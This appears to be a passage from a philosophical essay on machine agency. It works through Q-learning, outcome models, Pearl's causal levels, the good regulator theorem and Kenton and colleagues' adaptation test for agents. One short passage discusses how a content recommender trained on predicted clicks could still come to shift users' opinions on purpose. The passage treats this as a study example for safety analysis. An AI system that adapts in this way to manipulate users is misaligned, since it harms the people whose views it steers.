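For example, a game might start in a room with a coin and a key. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key earns no points but leads to a second room with a chest, and opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and $\alpha$ be 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one.

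| Game | Action | Reward + 0.9 × best next value | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the coin | 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Take the key | 0 + 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Open the chest | 10 + 0.9 × 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Take the key | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |

After the second game, the key still has an estimated value of 0, even though taking it led to 10 points, because the program updated that estimate before it opened the chest. The program has to take the key again while the coin still has the higher estimate, which is why such programs make some of their choices at random. When it does so in the third game, the value of the chest passes back to the key and raises its estimate to 9. From then on, the program prefers the key to the coin, which has an estimate of 1. A program that learned only from immediate rewards would keep taking the coin.

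AlexNet couldn't learn to take the key, because its training algorithm only compares an output with the correct label. By contrast, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues combined Q-learning with a neural network in 2015 to make DQN, which learned to play Atari games at a human level from the screen pixels and the score.

Butlin also applies his test to less obvious cases. In Monte Carlo control, a program plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each choice. It passes because these averages reflect the later effects of each choice, even though the program doesn't record which situation each choice led to. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally fails, because pulling a lever leaves the situation unchanged.

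The slot machine example seems to create a difficulty for Dretske's example of the bird. The bird is rewarded as soon as it pecks, so its learning looks much like learning which machine pays best. Butlin could answer that what matters is the bird's kind of learning process, which would also let it learn to fly to a place with pellets. If so, the pecking is an action partly because of what the bird could have learned in other circumstances.

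### Three kinds of policy in the same game

A very simple policy can still produce actions in this sense. In the game with the key, a reactive policy is enough. It takes the key whenever the program observes the first room and opens the chest whenever the program observes the second. Neither rule refers to the future. The later reward explains why the policy contains these rules, but the program doesn't need to consult the reward when it acts.

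Now suppose the chest is in the first room and the room looks the same whether or not the program has picked up the key. A reactive policy receives the same input in both situations, so it either reaches for the key every time or tries the chest every time. A stateful policy avoids this by recording whether the program has the key.

A stateful policy of this kind still uses a fixed set of variables, so if the key breaks in the lock, a record of whether the program has the key won't help. A person might notice that the hinges are rusty and lever the chest open with a poker, using knowledge about metal that she acquired elsewhere. Miehling and colleagues call this epistemic action generation. They place language models a level below it, but a model that finds the trains cancelled and suggests a coach instead seems to do the same sort of thing as the person with the poker.

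### Does an action need the right history?

Suppose someone records the choices of the trained program in the original game and uses supervised learning to train a second program to copy them. Both programs take the key and open the chest. Butlin holds that only the original program is acting. The recorded choices reflect the value of the chest, but the copy's learning algorithm did not use that value and only matched outputs to a list of correct answers.

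On Butlin's view, a system that can no longer learn still acts if its past learning was of the right kind, so the chess network's moves are actions if it learned by playing. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent, because it would have no history of learning.

This is hard to accept as part of a functional definition. The original and the copy can do the same things in the same circumstances, and anyone who wanted to protect the chest would have to guard it against both. Butlin's reason for relying on history is that AlexNet and DQN both do very little reasoning when they produce an output, so their present operation alone would not distinguish them. But the copy already differs from AlexNet in its present operation, because its outputs affect its later inputs and are well suited to those effects. Learning from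 later rewards seems better as evidence that a system's outputs serve an objective than as part of what makes them actions. This view implies that a robot programmed with an efficient route through one particular maze would also be acting, although it has learned nothing.

### Persistence and plasticity

An older approach is to look for goals in the pattern of behaviour, regardless of its origin. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, traces it through Edward Russell in 1945, Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1977. They identified two marks of goal pursuit, persistence and plasticity. Fulda defines persistence as the ability to reach a goal by keeping to a course despite disturbances, and plasticity as the ability to reach it by changing course to compensate for them.

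A cheetah chasing a gazelle keeps running over rough ground, and turns left if the gazelle jumps left. The evidence that it has a goal is how its path would have changed if the gazelle had moved differently, rather than the path it happened to take. Fulda points out that experimenters can test this by changing either the circumstances or the goal while keeping the other the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes to suit. Researchers have since tried to turn this kind of evidence into numerical measures of goal-directedness.

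The rock in the pipe fails the test because it would do nothing differently in a wider pipe. But some very simple things appear to pass. A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, taking a different path from each starting point. We can exclude the marble by putting a wall across the bowl, since the marble would come to rest against the wall, whereas a cheetah would run around it. However, the result then depends on which obstacles the tester tries, and a thermostat still appears to pass because it keeps a room's temperature steady despite open windows, cold nights and crowds of guests.

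In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett suggests also checking whether a single mechanism explains all the behaviour that looks like goal pursuit. One mechanism does so for the thermostat, so mentioning a goal adds nothing to the explanation. The cheetah's turns, leaps and changes of speed involve many mechanisms, but they all bring it closer to the gazelle.

Persistence and plasticity also apply to different things than Butlin's criterion does. Fulda finds them in white blood cells that chase bacteria and in the way bodies regulate their blood pressure, so a part of an organism can have goals. Fulda thinks guided missiles and thermostats also have goals but are not agents, because their designers set those goals.

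### Objectives from design, training and prompts

A thermostat gets its objective from its designers, DQN from the reward it receives in training, and a language model can get one from a user's prompt. Whether the model's text counts as action depends on which of these sources is enough to give a system an objective.

If a system's design is enough to make its output an action toward an objective, then every sentence a language model produces qualifies, because developers build these models to produce useful text. A thermostat's signal to the boiler and a spelling checker's underlining would also qualify.

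If the objective has to come from training, the kind of training matters. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model with only this training doesn't act. During training, its guess at one word doesn't affect which word it sees next, so it can't learn to choose words for their later effects. When people use the model to write, each word it produces does become part of its next input, but its training hasn't prepared it to make use of this. *AI assertion* reaches a related conclusion about assertion, arguing that the outputs of models with only this training do not have the function of describing anything.

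Developers now usually then train their models further by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding replies that people rate highly. Whether this meets Butlin's requirement depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, an early word can be rewarded for setting up a good ending, much as the key leads to the chest. If the whole reply is one output, the rating comes immediately and nothing follows, as with the slot machines.

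Training on longer tasks largely removes this ambiguity. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now build decisions over several steps into the learning process. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise treats the language model as a policy that uses feedback from its environment to choose actions. A model trained this way might search a timetable, which earns no reward by itself, to reach the page where it can book a ticket, and that search would count as an action by Butlin's criterion.

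A prompt works differently from both design and training. A request for a ticket to Leeds doesn't change the model's weights, and its influence normally ends with the conversation. The request can give the model an objective only because training has already made the model able to pursue objectives that users describe. Training rewarded the model for completing tasks or pleasing raters rather than for getting people to Leeds, so one could argue that the ticket is only a means to some other goal.

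Persistence and plasticity offer a more direct test of whether the prompt has given the model an objective. If the user asks for York instead, the model should book a different ticket, and if the railway's website is down, it should look for another seller. A model trained only to predict text might respond to the same request by writing a second customer's request underneath it, because the page could plausibly continue that way.

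## Outcome model: representing what an action will bring about

Miehling and colleagues make an outcome model a condition of agency but say little about what counts as representing an action's outcome. People credit systems with such models on three quite different grounds.

An explicit model is a separate component of the system that makes predictions. A conventional chess program has one, since it uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each possible move. A recoverable model is not a separate component, but a researcher can extract it, for instance by training a second program to work out from a neural network's activity where each move would lead. An ascribed model is one that an observer uses to describe the system, whatever is inside it. For example, anyone can describe a thermostat as predicting that the boiler will warm the room.

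The term "world model" is just as loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view a policy as containing an implicit world model. It also distinguishes passive models, which predict what comes next from what came before, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment will respond to an action. Only action-conditioned models are outcome models. For example, a network trained on station footage may predict train departures very well without representing anything a passenger could do.

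### Which kind of model the definition needs

An ascribed model can't be enough, because Miehling and colleagues grade the thermostat's outcome model as "none". They don't require an explicit model either, since they credit language models, which have no separate component for predicting outcomes, with a basic outcome model. That leaves recoverable models, and the definition seems to need the researcher to recover the model from a representation inside the system. Someone who watched a thermostat all winter could learn from its behaviour that boilers warm rooms, but the resulting model would be in the observer's head.

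The outcome-model condition also seems to require that the system use the representation. The definition's wording doesn't strictly require this, but Miehling and colleagues hold that action generation depends on the outcome model. Suppose a language model's internal activity encodes that a certain button buys a train ticket, but the language model presses the button only because it is large and green. The representation is correct but has no effect on the action.

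In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a system's internal states contain information about possible futures, that the system actively works out those futures, and that the information affects its choice. Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that a system uses some information, researchers have to remove or alter that information and check whether the system's behaviour changes.

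It is hard to establish even that a system's internal activity contains information about what its possible actions would bring about. Sion tried to read from a language model's internal activity where the routes it had not chosen would have led, but found that a decoder could sometimes get the answer by identifying the chosen route and eliminating it. When Sion designed pairs of tasks to block this shortcut, the decoder was right 52.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Sion points out that the information may still have been present, since the result shows only that this method didn't find it.

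A program can use an outcome model without simulating each future when it chooses. One such model is a "successor representation", a record of which situations tend to follow each action. In the game with the coin and the key, a program with this record would store the fact that taking the key leads to the second room and then to the open chest, and would store the value of the chest separately. If it learned that the chest was now empty, it could change that one value and immediately choose the coin. The Q-learning program stores only the number 9 for taking the key, which is not an outcome model, so it would have to play more games before it switched to the coin.

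### Pearl's three levels, with a heater

The three levels of causal knowledge that Miehling and colleagues borrow from Pearl let us answer different questions. Suppose someone logs the temperature of a flat for 200 hours, half in cold weather and half in mild weather. The heater always makes the flat 4 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be, but the occupants mostly use it in cold weather.

| Weather | Heater | Hours in the log | Average room temperature |
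|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | 90 | 16° |
| Cold | Off | 10 | 12° |
| Mild | On | 10 | 24° |
| Mild | Off | 90 | 20° |

At the level of association, one can ask how warm the flat tends to be when the heater is on. Writing $T$ for the temperature and $H$ for the heater, the log gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid H=\text{on}] = \frac{90 \times 16 + 10 \times 24}{100} = 16.8$$

and the same calculation for the hours with the heater off gives 19.2. The flat is 2.4 degrees colder, on average, when the heater is on.

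At the level of intervention, the question is how warm the flat will be if someone switches the heater on regardless of the weather. Pearl writes this as $do(H=\text{on})$. Since switching on the heater doesn't change the weather, the two kinds of weather keep their equal shares:

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid do(H=\text{on})] = 0.5 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 24 = 20$$

Switching it off in the same way gives 16, so the heater's true effect is 4 degrees of warming.

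At the counterfactual level, the question is about something that has already happened. On one cold evening the heater was on and the flat reached 17 degrees, a degree above the usual figure, because there were guests. How warm would it have been without the heater? The answer requires a model of how each temperature comes about, such as

$$T = B + 4H + U$$

where $B$ is 12 in cold weather and 20 in mild weather, $H$ is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off, and $U$ is whatever was special about the occasion. The observed 17 degrees means that $U$ was 1. Keeping the guests and removing the heater gives 13 degrees, whereas the average for cold hours without the heater is only 12.

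If asked to warm the flat, a system limited to association, with access only to the heater and the room temperature, would turn the heater off, because "off" goes with 19.2 degrees and "on" with 16.8. On a cold day, the flat would end up at 12 degrees. The same system could predict the temperature from the heater's indicator light quite accurately as long as the occupants controlled the switch, but its predictions would fail when it started acting on them.

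Correlations can be enough to predict an action's effect if they include the right variables. In the cold hours alone, the log shows 16 degrees with the heater on and 12 with it off, and this difference of 4 degrees is correct. But a system can't tell from the correlations which variables to include. A system that can act can instead flip the switch at random and record what happens. The weather would then have no influence on the switch, and the averages in the new log would approach 20 degrees with the heater on and 16 with it off.

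The example suggests that association is too low a threshold for this condition, although Miehling and colleagues place language models at that level. A system at the level of association represents which outcomes accompany an action, and these can be the opposite of what the action causes. Intervention is a more natural minimum. A system does not need the counterfactual level to choose its next action, but that level helps it learn from a single case, such as by working out whether the heater or the guests made the difference.

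### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that designing a regulator, a device that keeps something under control, unavoidably involves making a model. They noted that engineers had treated this as just one possible approach. Some people believe the theorem settles whether successful systems need models.

In their setting, a system is in some state $s$, the regulator responds with an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

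$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) notes that it doesn't matter which outcome that is. A heating system that always leaves a room at 5 degrees therefore scores as well as one that always leaves it at 20.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators assign a single action to each state, $r = f(s)$, instead of choosing at random among several. They call this mapping a model. If two states need different actions to reach the same outcome, the regulator has to respond to them differently, so its actions mirror the system's states to some extent. The blog post calls this result "almost trivial".

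The mirroring can be so coarse that the regulator's action doesn't depend on the system's state at all. A robot that controls a lamp might have one button that turns the lamp off and another that reverses its state. If the robot always presses "off", the lamp always ends up off and the entropy of the outcome is zero. This constant policy assigns one action to each state of the lamp, just as $f(s) = 5$ assigns a number to each value of $s$, and no regulator could be simpler. The policy satisfies the theorem, yet the robot needs no sensor and has no information about the lamp.

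In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth states more carefully that the proof shows every optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then chooses an action based on it. The regulator itself need not work out the state. Wentworth also gives a condition under which a regulator must build an internal model, a result that belongs with other attempts to show that competence requires a model.

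Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of a model covers systems that don't use one. Thobani instead requires that a model make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and that the agent can use these representations to guide what it does. The robot with the "off" button meets neither requirement. Together, the two requirements are close to what the outcome model condition needs, and much stronger than what Conant and Ashby proved.

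### Models in the observer and models in the system

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead accept that the observer supplies the model. This lets them prove a theorem about every good regulator, whereas Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only the simplest ones.

The observer begins by choosing a "good set", the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. For a thermostat these might be all the states in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some non-empty region $R$ that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute a belief to each internal state $x$ of the agent, namely that the environment is in one of the states $y$ that can accompany $x$ within $R$:

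$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

For example, the observer might interpret the thermostat's "heating" state as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, and its "off" state as the belief that the room is between 22 and 25. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed this way always change coherently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that someone reasoning from the old belief could not rule out. The new belief may also include other possibilities, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

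The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer attributes one unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere it should be. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast it with the model of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and witness in ways that matter for solving the case. Most systems of interest fall in between, and Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a way to measure where a given system falls.

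They acknowledge that the observer's contribution includes the boundary of the agent, its goal and the way it is supposed to be achieving that goal. Another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. But the interpretation isn't arbitrary, because it is possible only if the system's behaviour has the right pattern. This is Dennett's position supported by a proof, but it does not improve the outcome model condition, because if even a doorstop has an ascribed model, having one cannot help to separate agents from other things.

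In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) focus on the gap between the observer's "as-if" model of a system and what goes on inside it. They mention Braitenberg vehicles, simple imaginary machines with sensors wired directly to their motors. If each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, the vehicle will turn toward a lamp and run into it. Onlookers readily say that it wants to reach the light, although its wiring contains no prediction about light or wheels.

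Horibe and Suzuki suggest looking for quantities that a system produces for itself and that then constrain its behaviour. One of their examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which responds to a rise in temperature by shutting down genes for respiration, in anticipation of losing oxygen. The bacteria can evolve a weaker response if the correlation between temperature and oxygen reverses. The anticipation therefore seems to be a property of the bacterium and not just the biologist's interpretation. It still isn't an outcome model, because the bacterium anticipates a change that will happen whatever it does.

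### A table of best actions

A lookup table that lists the best action for every possible input is a useful test of the condition. A system that follows the table behaves exactly like a perfect planner. Programmers have built complete tables of this kind for small problems, such as chess endgames with up to seven pieces.

A system with only this table has no outcome model by the standard set out above, because each row pairs a situation with an action and leaves out what the action leads to. An observer can still ascribe a model to the system, since Virgo and colleagues proved that this is possible for anything that succeeds.

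Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that realistic agents could not rely on a table to choose their actions, partly because the table would be too large. A table for deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus would need a row for every combination of weather, delays, timing and goals. Twenty yes-or-no features require more than a million rows, and each further feature doubles the number. This growth is a good reason to expect that capable systems don't use such tables, but it doesn't show that a system that did use one would have a model.

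The part about unforeseen goals is more revealing. In their example, there is an 80% chance of rain, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5. Walking is therefore worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't:

$$0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 5 = -3$$

If the bus is worth 0, the table's entry for this situation is "take the bus". Now suppose the person stops minding the rain. Someone with a model drops the −10, finds that walking is worth +5, and walks. The table contains only "take the bus", without the values for rain and exercise, so the system can't recalculate. At best it can estimate an answer from the entries for similar cases. Adlam and colleagues call this "naive interpolation", and it goes wrong when features of the environment interact in unexpected ways.

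If the goal were made part of the input, with a separate row for each combination of situation and goal, the table would cover every goal its maker had thought of but still fail on any other. Adlam and colleagues admit that the contrast with systems that have models is one of degree, since those systems also rely on similarities to past cases. But the table still lacks information about outcomes that the system could put to a new use.

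A good table of best actions can be made without anyone having a model of outcomes. The Q-learning program built its table of estimates by trial and error, and one could copy the action it rated highest in each room into a table of best actions without anyone having to predict what the key was for. The makers of the chess tables did need a model, because they computed the tables by working backwards from checkmate according to the rules. But a table doesn't have a model just because its maker did, and the thermostat likewise didn't gain one from the engineer's knowledge of boilers.

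### Is outcome modelling the essence of agency?

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, gives outcome modelling a larger role than Miehling and colleagues do. A functional kind groups things by what they do, not what they are made of, so it can include both animals and machines. Drawing on computational neuroscience, Davoody Beni argues that the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions is the "super-explanatory" property of agency, the one that explains the other features agents share.

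The proposal is attractive because one ability, comparing what would happen under different actions, would explain how a system can plan ahead, find another route when the usual one is blocked, and pursue a new goal without starting from scratch. In an earlier paper, *Carving teleology at its joints* (2024), Davoody Beni and the neuroscientist Karl Friston use a similar criterion to separate agents from other things that tend toward an end state. They compare a cup of tea that cools to room temperature with a person who adds milk to cool her tea. The tea's next temperature depends only on its present temperature and its surroundings. The person acts on an expectation about what the milk will do, and may first take a small sip, weighing the risk of a scalded tongue against what she would learn. By this criterion, evolution, like the cooling tea, is not an agent, because natural selection works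 without foresight.

The word "counterfactual" can mislead here, because the person with the milk is comparing the future results of actions she could take now, which is intervention on Pearl's ladder of causation. She doesn't need to work out how yesterday's tea would have turned out if she had made it differently.

Beni and Friston's version relies on Friston's free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as keeping surprise low. This brings back the problem of the observer. Horibe and Suzuki point out that, under the principle, even simple feedback systems can count as making inferences from a model, although the observer ascribed the model to them. Beni and Friston themselves warn against treating every feature of such mathematical models as a literal part of the system. If modelling outcomes is the essence of agency, the system itself has to implement the model.

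A more serious objection is that some systems appear to be agents without modelling outcomes. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model to search ahead are also capable of what he calls acting for reasons. DQN, a program that plays Atari games, has no model for predicting the next screen. Its stored values are enough to explain how it adjusts its moves to whatever appears and keeps scoring. If DQN is an agent, outcome modelling can't be what explains agency in general.

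DQN does much of what the essential property was supposed to explain, so Davoody Beni would need some support beyond the definition to deny that it is a genuine agent. It seems better to treat outcome modelling as the mark of one important kind of agency. Stored values explain why a player keeps taking the key, but not why a player who hears that the chest is empty takes the coin instead.

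## Adaptation: changing behaviour when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define agency solely in terms of adaptation. In their account, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The idea is that an agent acts to bring about a result. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

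The word "would" excludes accidental success. Suppose two mice are in a box where the cheese is usually on the right. One goes right because it has found cheese there, and the other because a stiff leg makes it veer that way, so their records are identical. If someone moves the cheese to the left and gives both mice time to find out, only the first changes direction. The second had been reaching the cheese by accident, like the rock that happens to fit a pipe.

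A definition based only on actual behaviour can't separate the two. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if its behaviour takes much less space to describe as the pursuit of an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition could count the rock as an agent. It also fails for very simple choices, because describing an objective can't be much shorter than saying "always goes right".

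### The mouse on the ice

In a similar example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

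Three ordinary variables describe a single trial, and each has a mechanism that determines how it depends on the variables before it. Kenton and colleagues draw the mechanisms as extra variables, marked with a tilde, and call the resulting diagram a mechanised causal graph.

| Variable | What it records in one trial | Mechanism behind it |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | Whether the mouse chooses left or right | $\tilde{D}$: the mouse's decision rule |
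| $X$ | Where the mouse ends up | $\tilde{X}$: how slippery the floor is ($p$) |
| $U$ | Whether the mouse gets the cheese | $\tilde{U}$: where the cheese usually is ($q$) |

The ordinary variables form a chain, $D \to X \to U$, because the choice affects the position and the position affects whether the mouse eats. If the mouse is an agent, there are also arrows between the mechanisms, $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$, because a change in the ice or in the cheese's usual place would change the mouse's decision rule. These arrows run against the order of events, since the mouse reaches the cheese after choosing.

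An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. If she picks up the mouse after it has set off and puts it down on the left, she changes $X$ in one trial. This is a post-policy intervention, because the mouse has no chance to revise its rule. If she roughens the floor for several hundred trials, she changes $p$, and the mouse can learn about the change and choose differently. Only this second kind, called a pre-policy intervention, can test for adaptation. So a language model hasn't failed the test if it presses a website button that stopped working a moment ago, because it has had no chance to learn about the change.

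To know what the mouse should do, we need the probability of getting the cheese from each side. Choosing right succeeds if the mouse doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$V(\text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

$$V(\text{left}) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$$

The experimenter can now change $p$, $q$ or both:

| $p$ | $q$ | Value of right | Value of left | Best choice |
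|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

Moving the cheese so that $q$ is 0.1 changes the mouse's best choice from right to left. If the floor is also so slippery that $p$ is 0.25, the best choice is right again, because the mouse usually slides the wrong way and has to aim right to reach the left. If $q$ falls only to 0.6 and $p$ is unchanged, right is still better, but by less.

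A mouse that keeps going right when $q$ is 0.6 has therefore adapted perfectly well. Unchanged behaviour counts against agency only if the change made some other action better. An experimenter who tried only $q = 0.6$, or who changed both numbers at once as in the third row, would see the learning mouse and the stiff-legged mouse do the same thing. Subtracting one value from the other shows which changes are informative:

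$$V(\text{right}) - V(\text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

A useful test has to change the sign of this product. If $p$ is exactly 0.5, the product is zero wherever the cheese is, so even an ideal mouse has no reason to follow the cheese on that floor. The direction of the response matters too. A mouse has not adapted if it switches sides because the new floor frightens it.

### Finding agents by experiment

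The mouse adapts its rule to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but presumably it cares about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues test this by cutting links in the diagram. If the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Nothing in the diagram comes after the cheese, so there is no further link to cut, and the cheese counts as the goal.

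A second check is to move the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses. Its rule should then no longer depend on where the cheese is. If the rule still changes with the cheese's location, the cause must be something other than the effects of the mouse's choices.

Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into three algorithms. The first produces the mechanised causal graph from experimental results that show how each variable behaves under every combination of settings of the others. For each ordered pair of variables, it holds the remaining variables fixed, varies the first of the pair and checks whether the second responds. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the remaining four. The second algorithm converts the finished graph into a "game graph", which labels the decisions and goals and groups them into agents.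 The third converts a game graph back into a mechanised one.

The game graph is provably correct under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents always choose the best available decision rule, whatever the experimenter changes. Real mice don't always do this, because they explore, forget and form habits. Agents must also break ties consistently, never switching between equally good rules without a reason, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Only decisions may have mechanisms that respond to a goal in the way described above.

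The remaining assumption is that each agent's decisions and goals form a separate connected group. It fails when a person and a robot share a goal, and the algorithm merges them into a single agent. It also fails when a decision can benefit the agent only by changing how somebody else decides, and the algorithm misses that decision. Kenton and colleagues show that weaker assumptions are enough to find every decision, but at the risk of mislabelling other things as decisions. The results also depend on which variables the experimenter included.

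Few people will run the full procedure on a real system, but thinking it through can reveal mistakes in a safety analysis. Some researchers had proposed training a content recommender to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would normally build such a model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. In the functional sense, the recommender would then be influencing people on purpose, because it would be adapting to how its recommendations affect them.

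### The thermostat and the trained policy

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a thermostat that switches the device on when the room is warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent.

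They treat a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the frozen policy behaves the same even if its actions come to have different effects, so it generally isn't an agent by itself.

The chess network fails this test. It responds to each new position, but a new position does not change what its moves do or what counts as winning, so the network is applying the same policy even when it chooses a different move. If the organisers of a tournament announced that the player who gets checkmated wins, the network would keep choosing moves that help it checkmate its opponent.

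Kenton and colleagues regard the role of the creation process as an important insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Knowing what training rewarded certainly helps to predict what a frozen policy will tend to bring about. But considering the creation process is too permissive as a way of attributing agency. Cutlers would make something other than spoons if soup were solid, so a spoon together with its cutler would also count as an agent. The pair counts only because the cutler is an agent, which is no evidence that the spoon is one.

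Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, comes close to accepting this in the comments below Kenton and colleagues' online summary. Ryan Carey had asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted both with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt's reply treats evolution as an agent, but Beni and Friston argue that it isn't one because it has no foresight.

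Miehling and colleagues evidently have proper agents in mind, since they exclude the thermostat without counting its designers' adaptation as its own. Sometimes, though, the process that creates a system is still running and counts as part of the system. For example, a film recommender that retrains every night adapts as a whole, even though the copy that serves films on a given evening may be frozen.

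### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

The conclusion about frozen policies has an important exception. Suppose the mouse on the ice chooses the same side as last time if it found cheese there, and otherwise switches sides. This rule never changes, and the mouse only has to remember the last trial to follow it.

With the original settings, going right brings cheese 70% of the time, and the mouse then goes right again. Going left brings no cheese 70% of the time, and the mouse then switches to the right. Either way, there is a 70% chance that it goes right next. If the experimenter sets $q$ to 0.1, then by the same reasoning the mouse soon goes left 70% of the time. It gets cheese in only 58% of trials, compared with 70% for the best policy, but it shifts towards the better side although nobody has altered its rule. It also stores nothing about ice or probabilities, which counts against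 the view that all adaptation requires a causal model.

Neural networks can do something similar on a larger scale. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. The network played a long series of games in which it had to choose between two levers with unknown chances of paying out. Wang and colleagues then fixed the weights and gave the network a new pair of levers. It still learned which to choose, using only the changing activity inside it.

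Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write this kind of policy as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $o_t$ is the current observation and $C_t$ is the context, which might contain earlier actions, their results and any notes.

Such a network fails Kenton and colleagues' test if "policy" means the complete function from every possible history to an action, because fixed weights fix that function. It can pass if "policy" means how the network would respond to situations given what has happened so far, because that changes with the context. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the same policy can count as adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour one counts.

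I think there are good reasons to count the network as adapting. Under the complete-history reading, hardly anything adapts. Even a program that updates its weights after every trial uses a fixed learning algorithm to do so, so its complete function from histories to actions never changes either, and the same might be true of a person.

Kenton and colleagues' mathematics also supports the more permissive reading. Carey objected that their method requires someone to decide in advance which parts of a physical system are its policy. Everitt replied that the division can come from repetition, and cited an appendix about a program that repeatedly chooses a lever and receives a reward. The program's policy in round 2 depends on the lever it chose in round 1 and the reward it received. If we leave out the details of round 1 and merge the two rounds into one diagram, the result has an arrow to the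 program's policy from whatever determines the levers' rewards. This derivation doesn't require the program's code to change.

In describing language-model agents, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes executing a policy that a developer specified from generating one while the system is running, with many degrees in between. A language model's plan for buying a particular ticket doesn't exist until someone asks for the ticket, but the generator of such plans stays fixed.

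Run and Ding also require that the context contain evidence from which the model can improve its later decisions. They warn about stale context, meaning evidence that was correct before the world changed. For example, if a language model's notes record a hundred successful purchases with one button, a single failure may not make it stop using that button.

People also disagree about what happens inside these networks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that performance on new tasks rises as the context grows, and argues that the network must be carrying out some form of reinforcement learning as it processes the context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies language models given a raw record of past attempts and rewards, and concludes that they do something closer to learning from examples. This matters for the adaptation condition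 because a model that merely copied the attempts in its context would repeat the failures along with the successes. A tester could fill the context with failed attempts and check whether the model avoids repeating them.

### Context, weights and strategy

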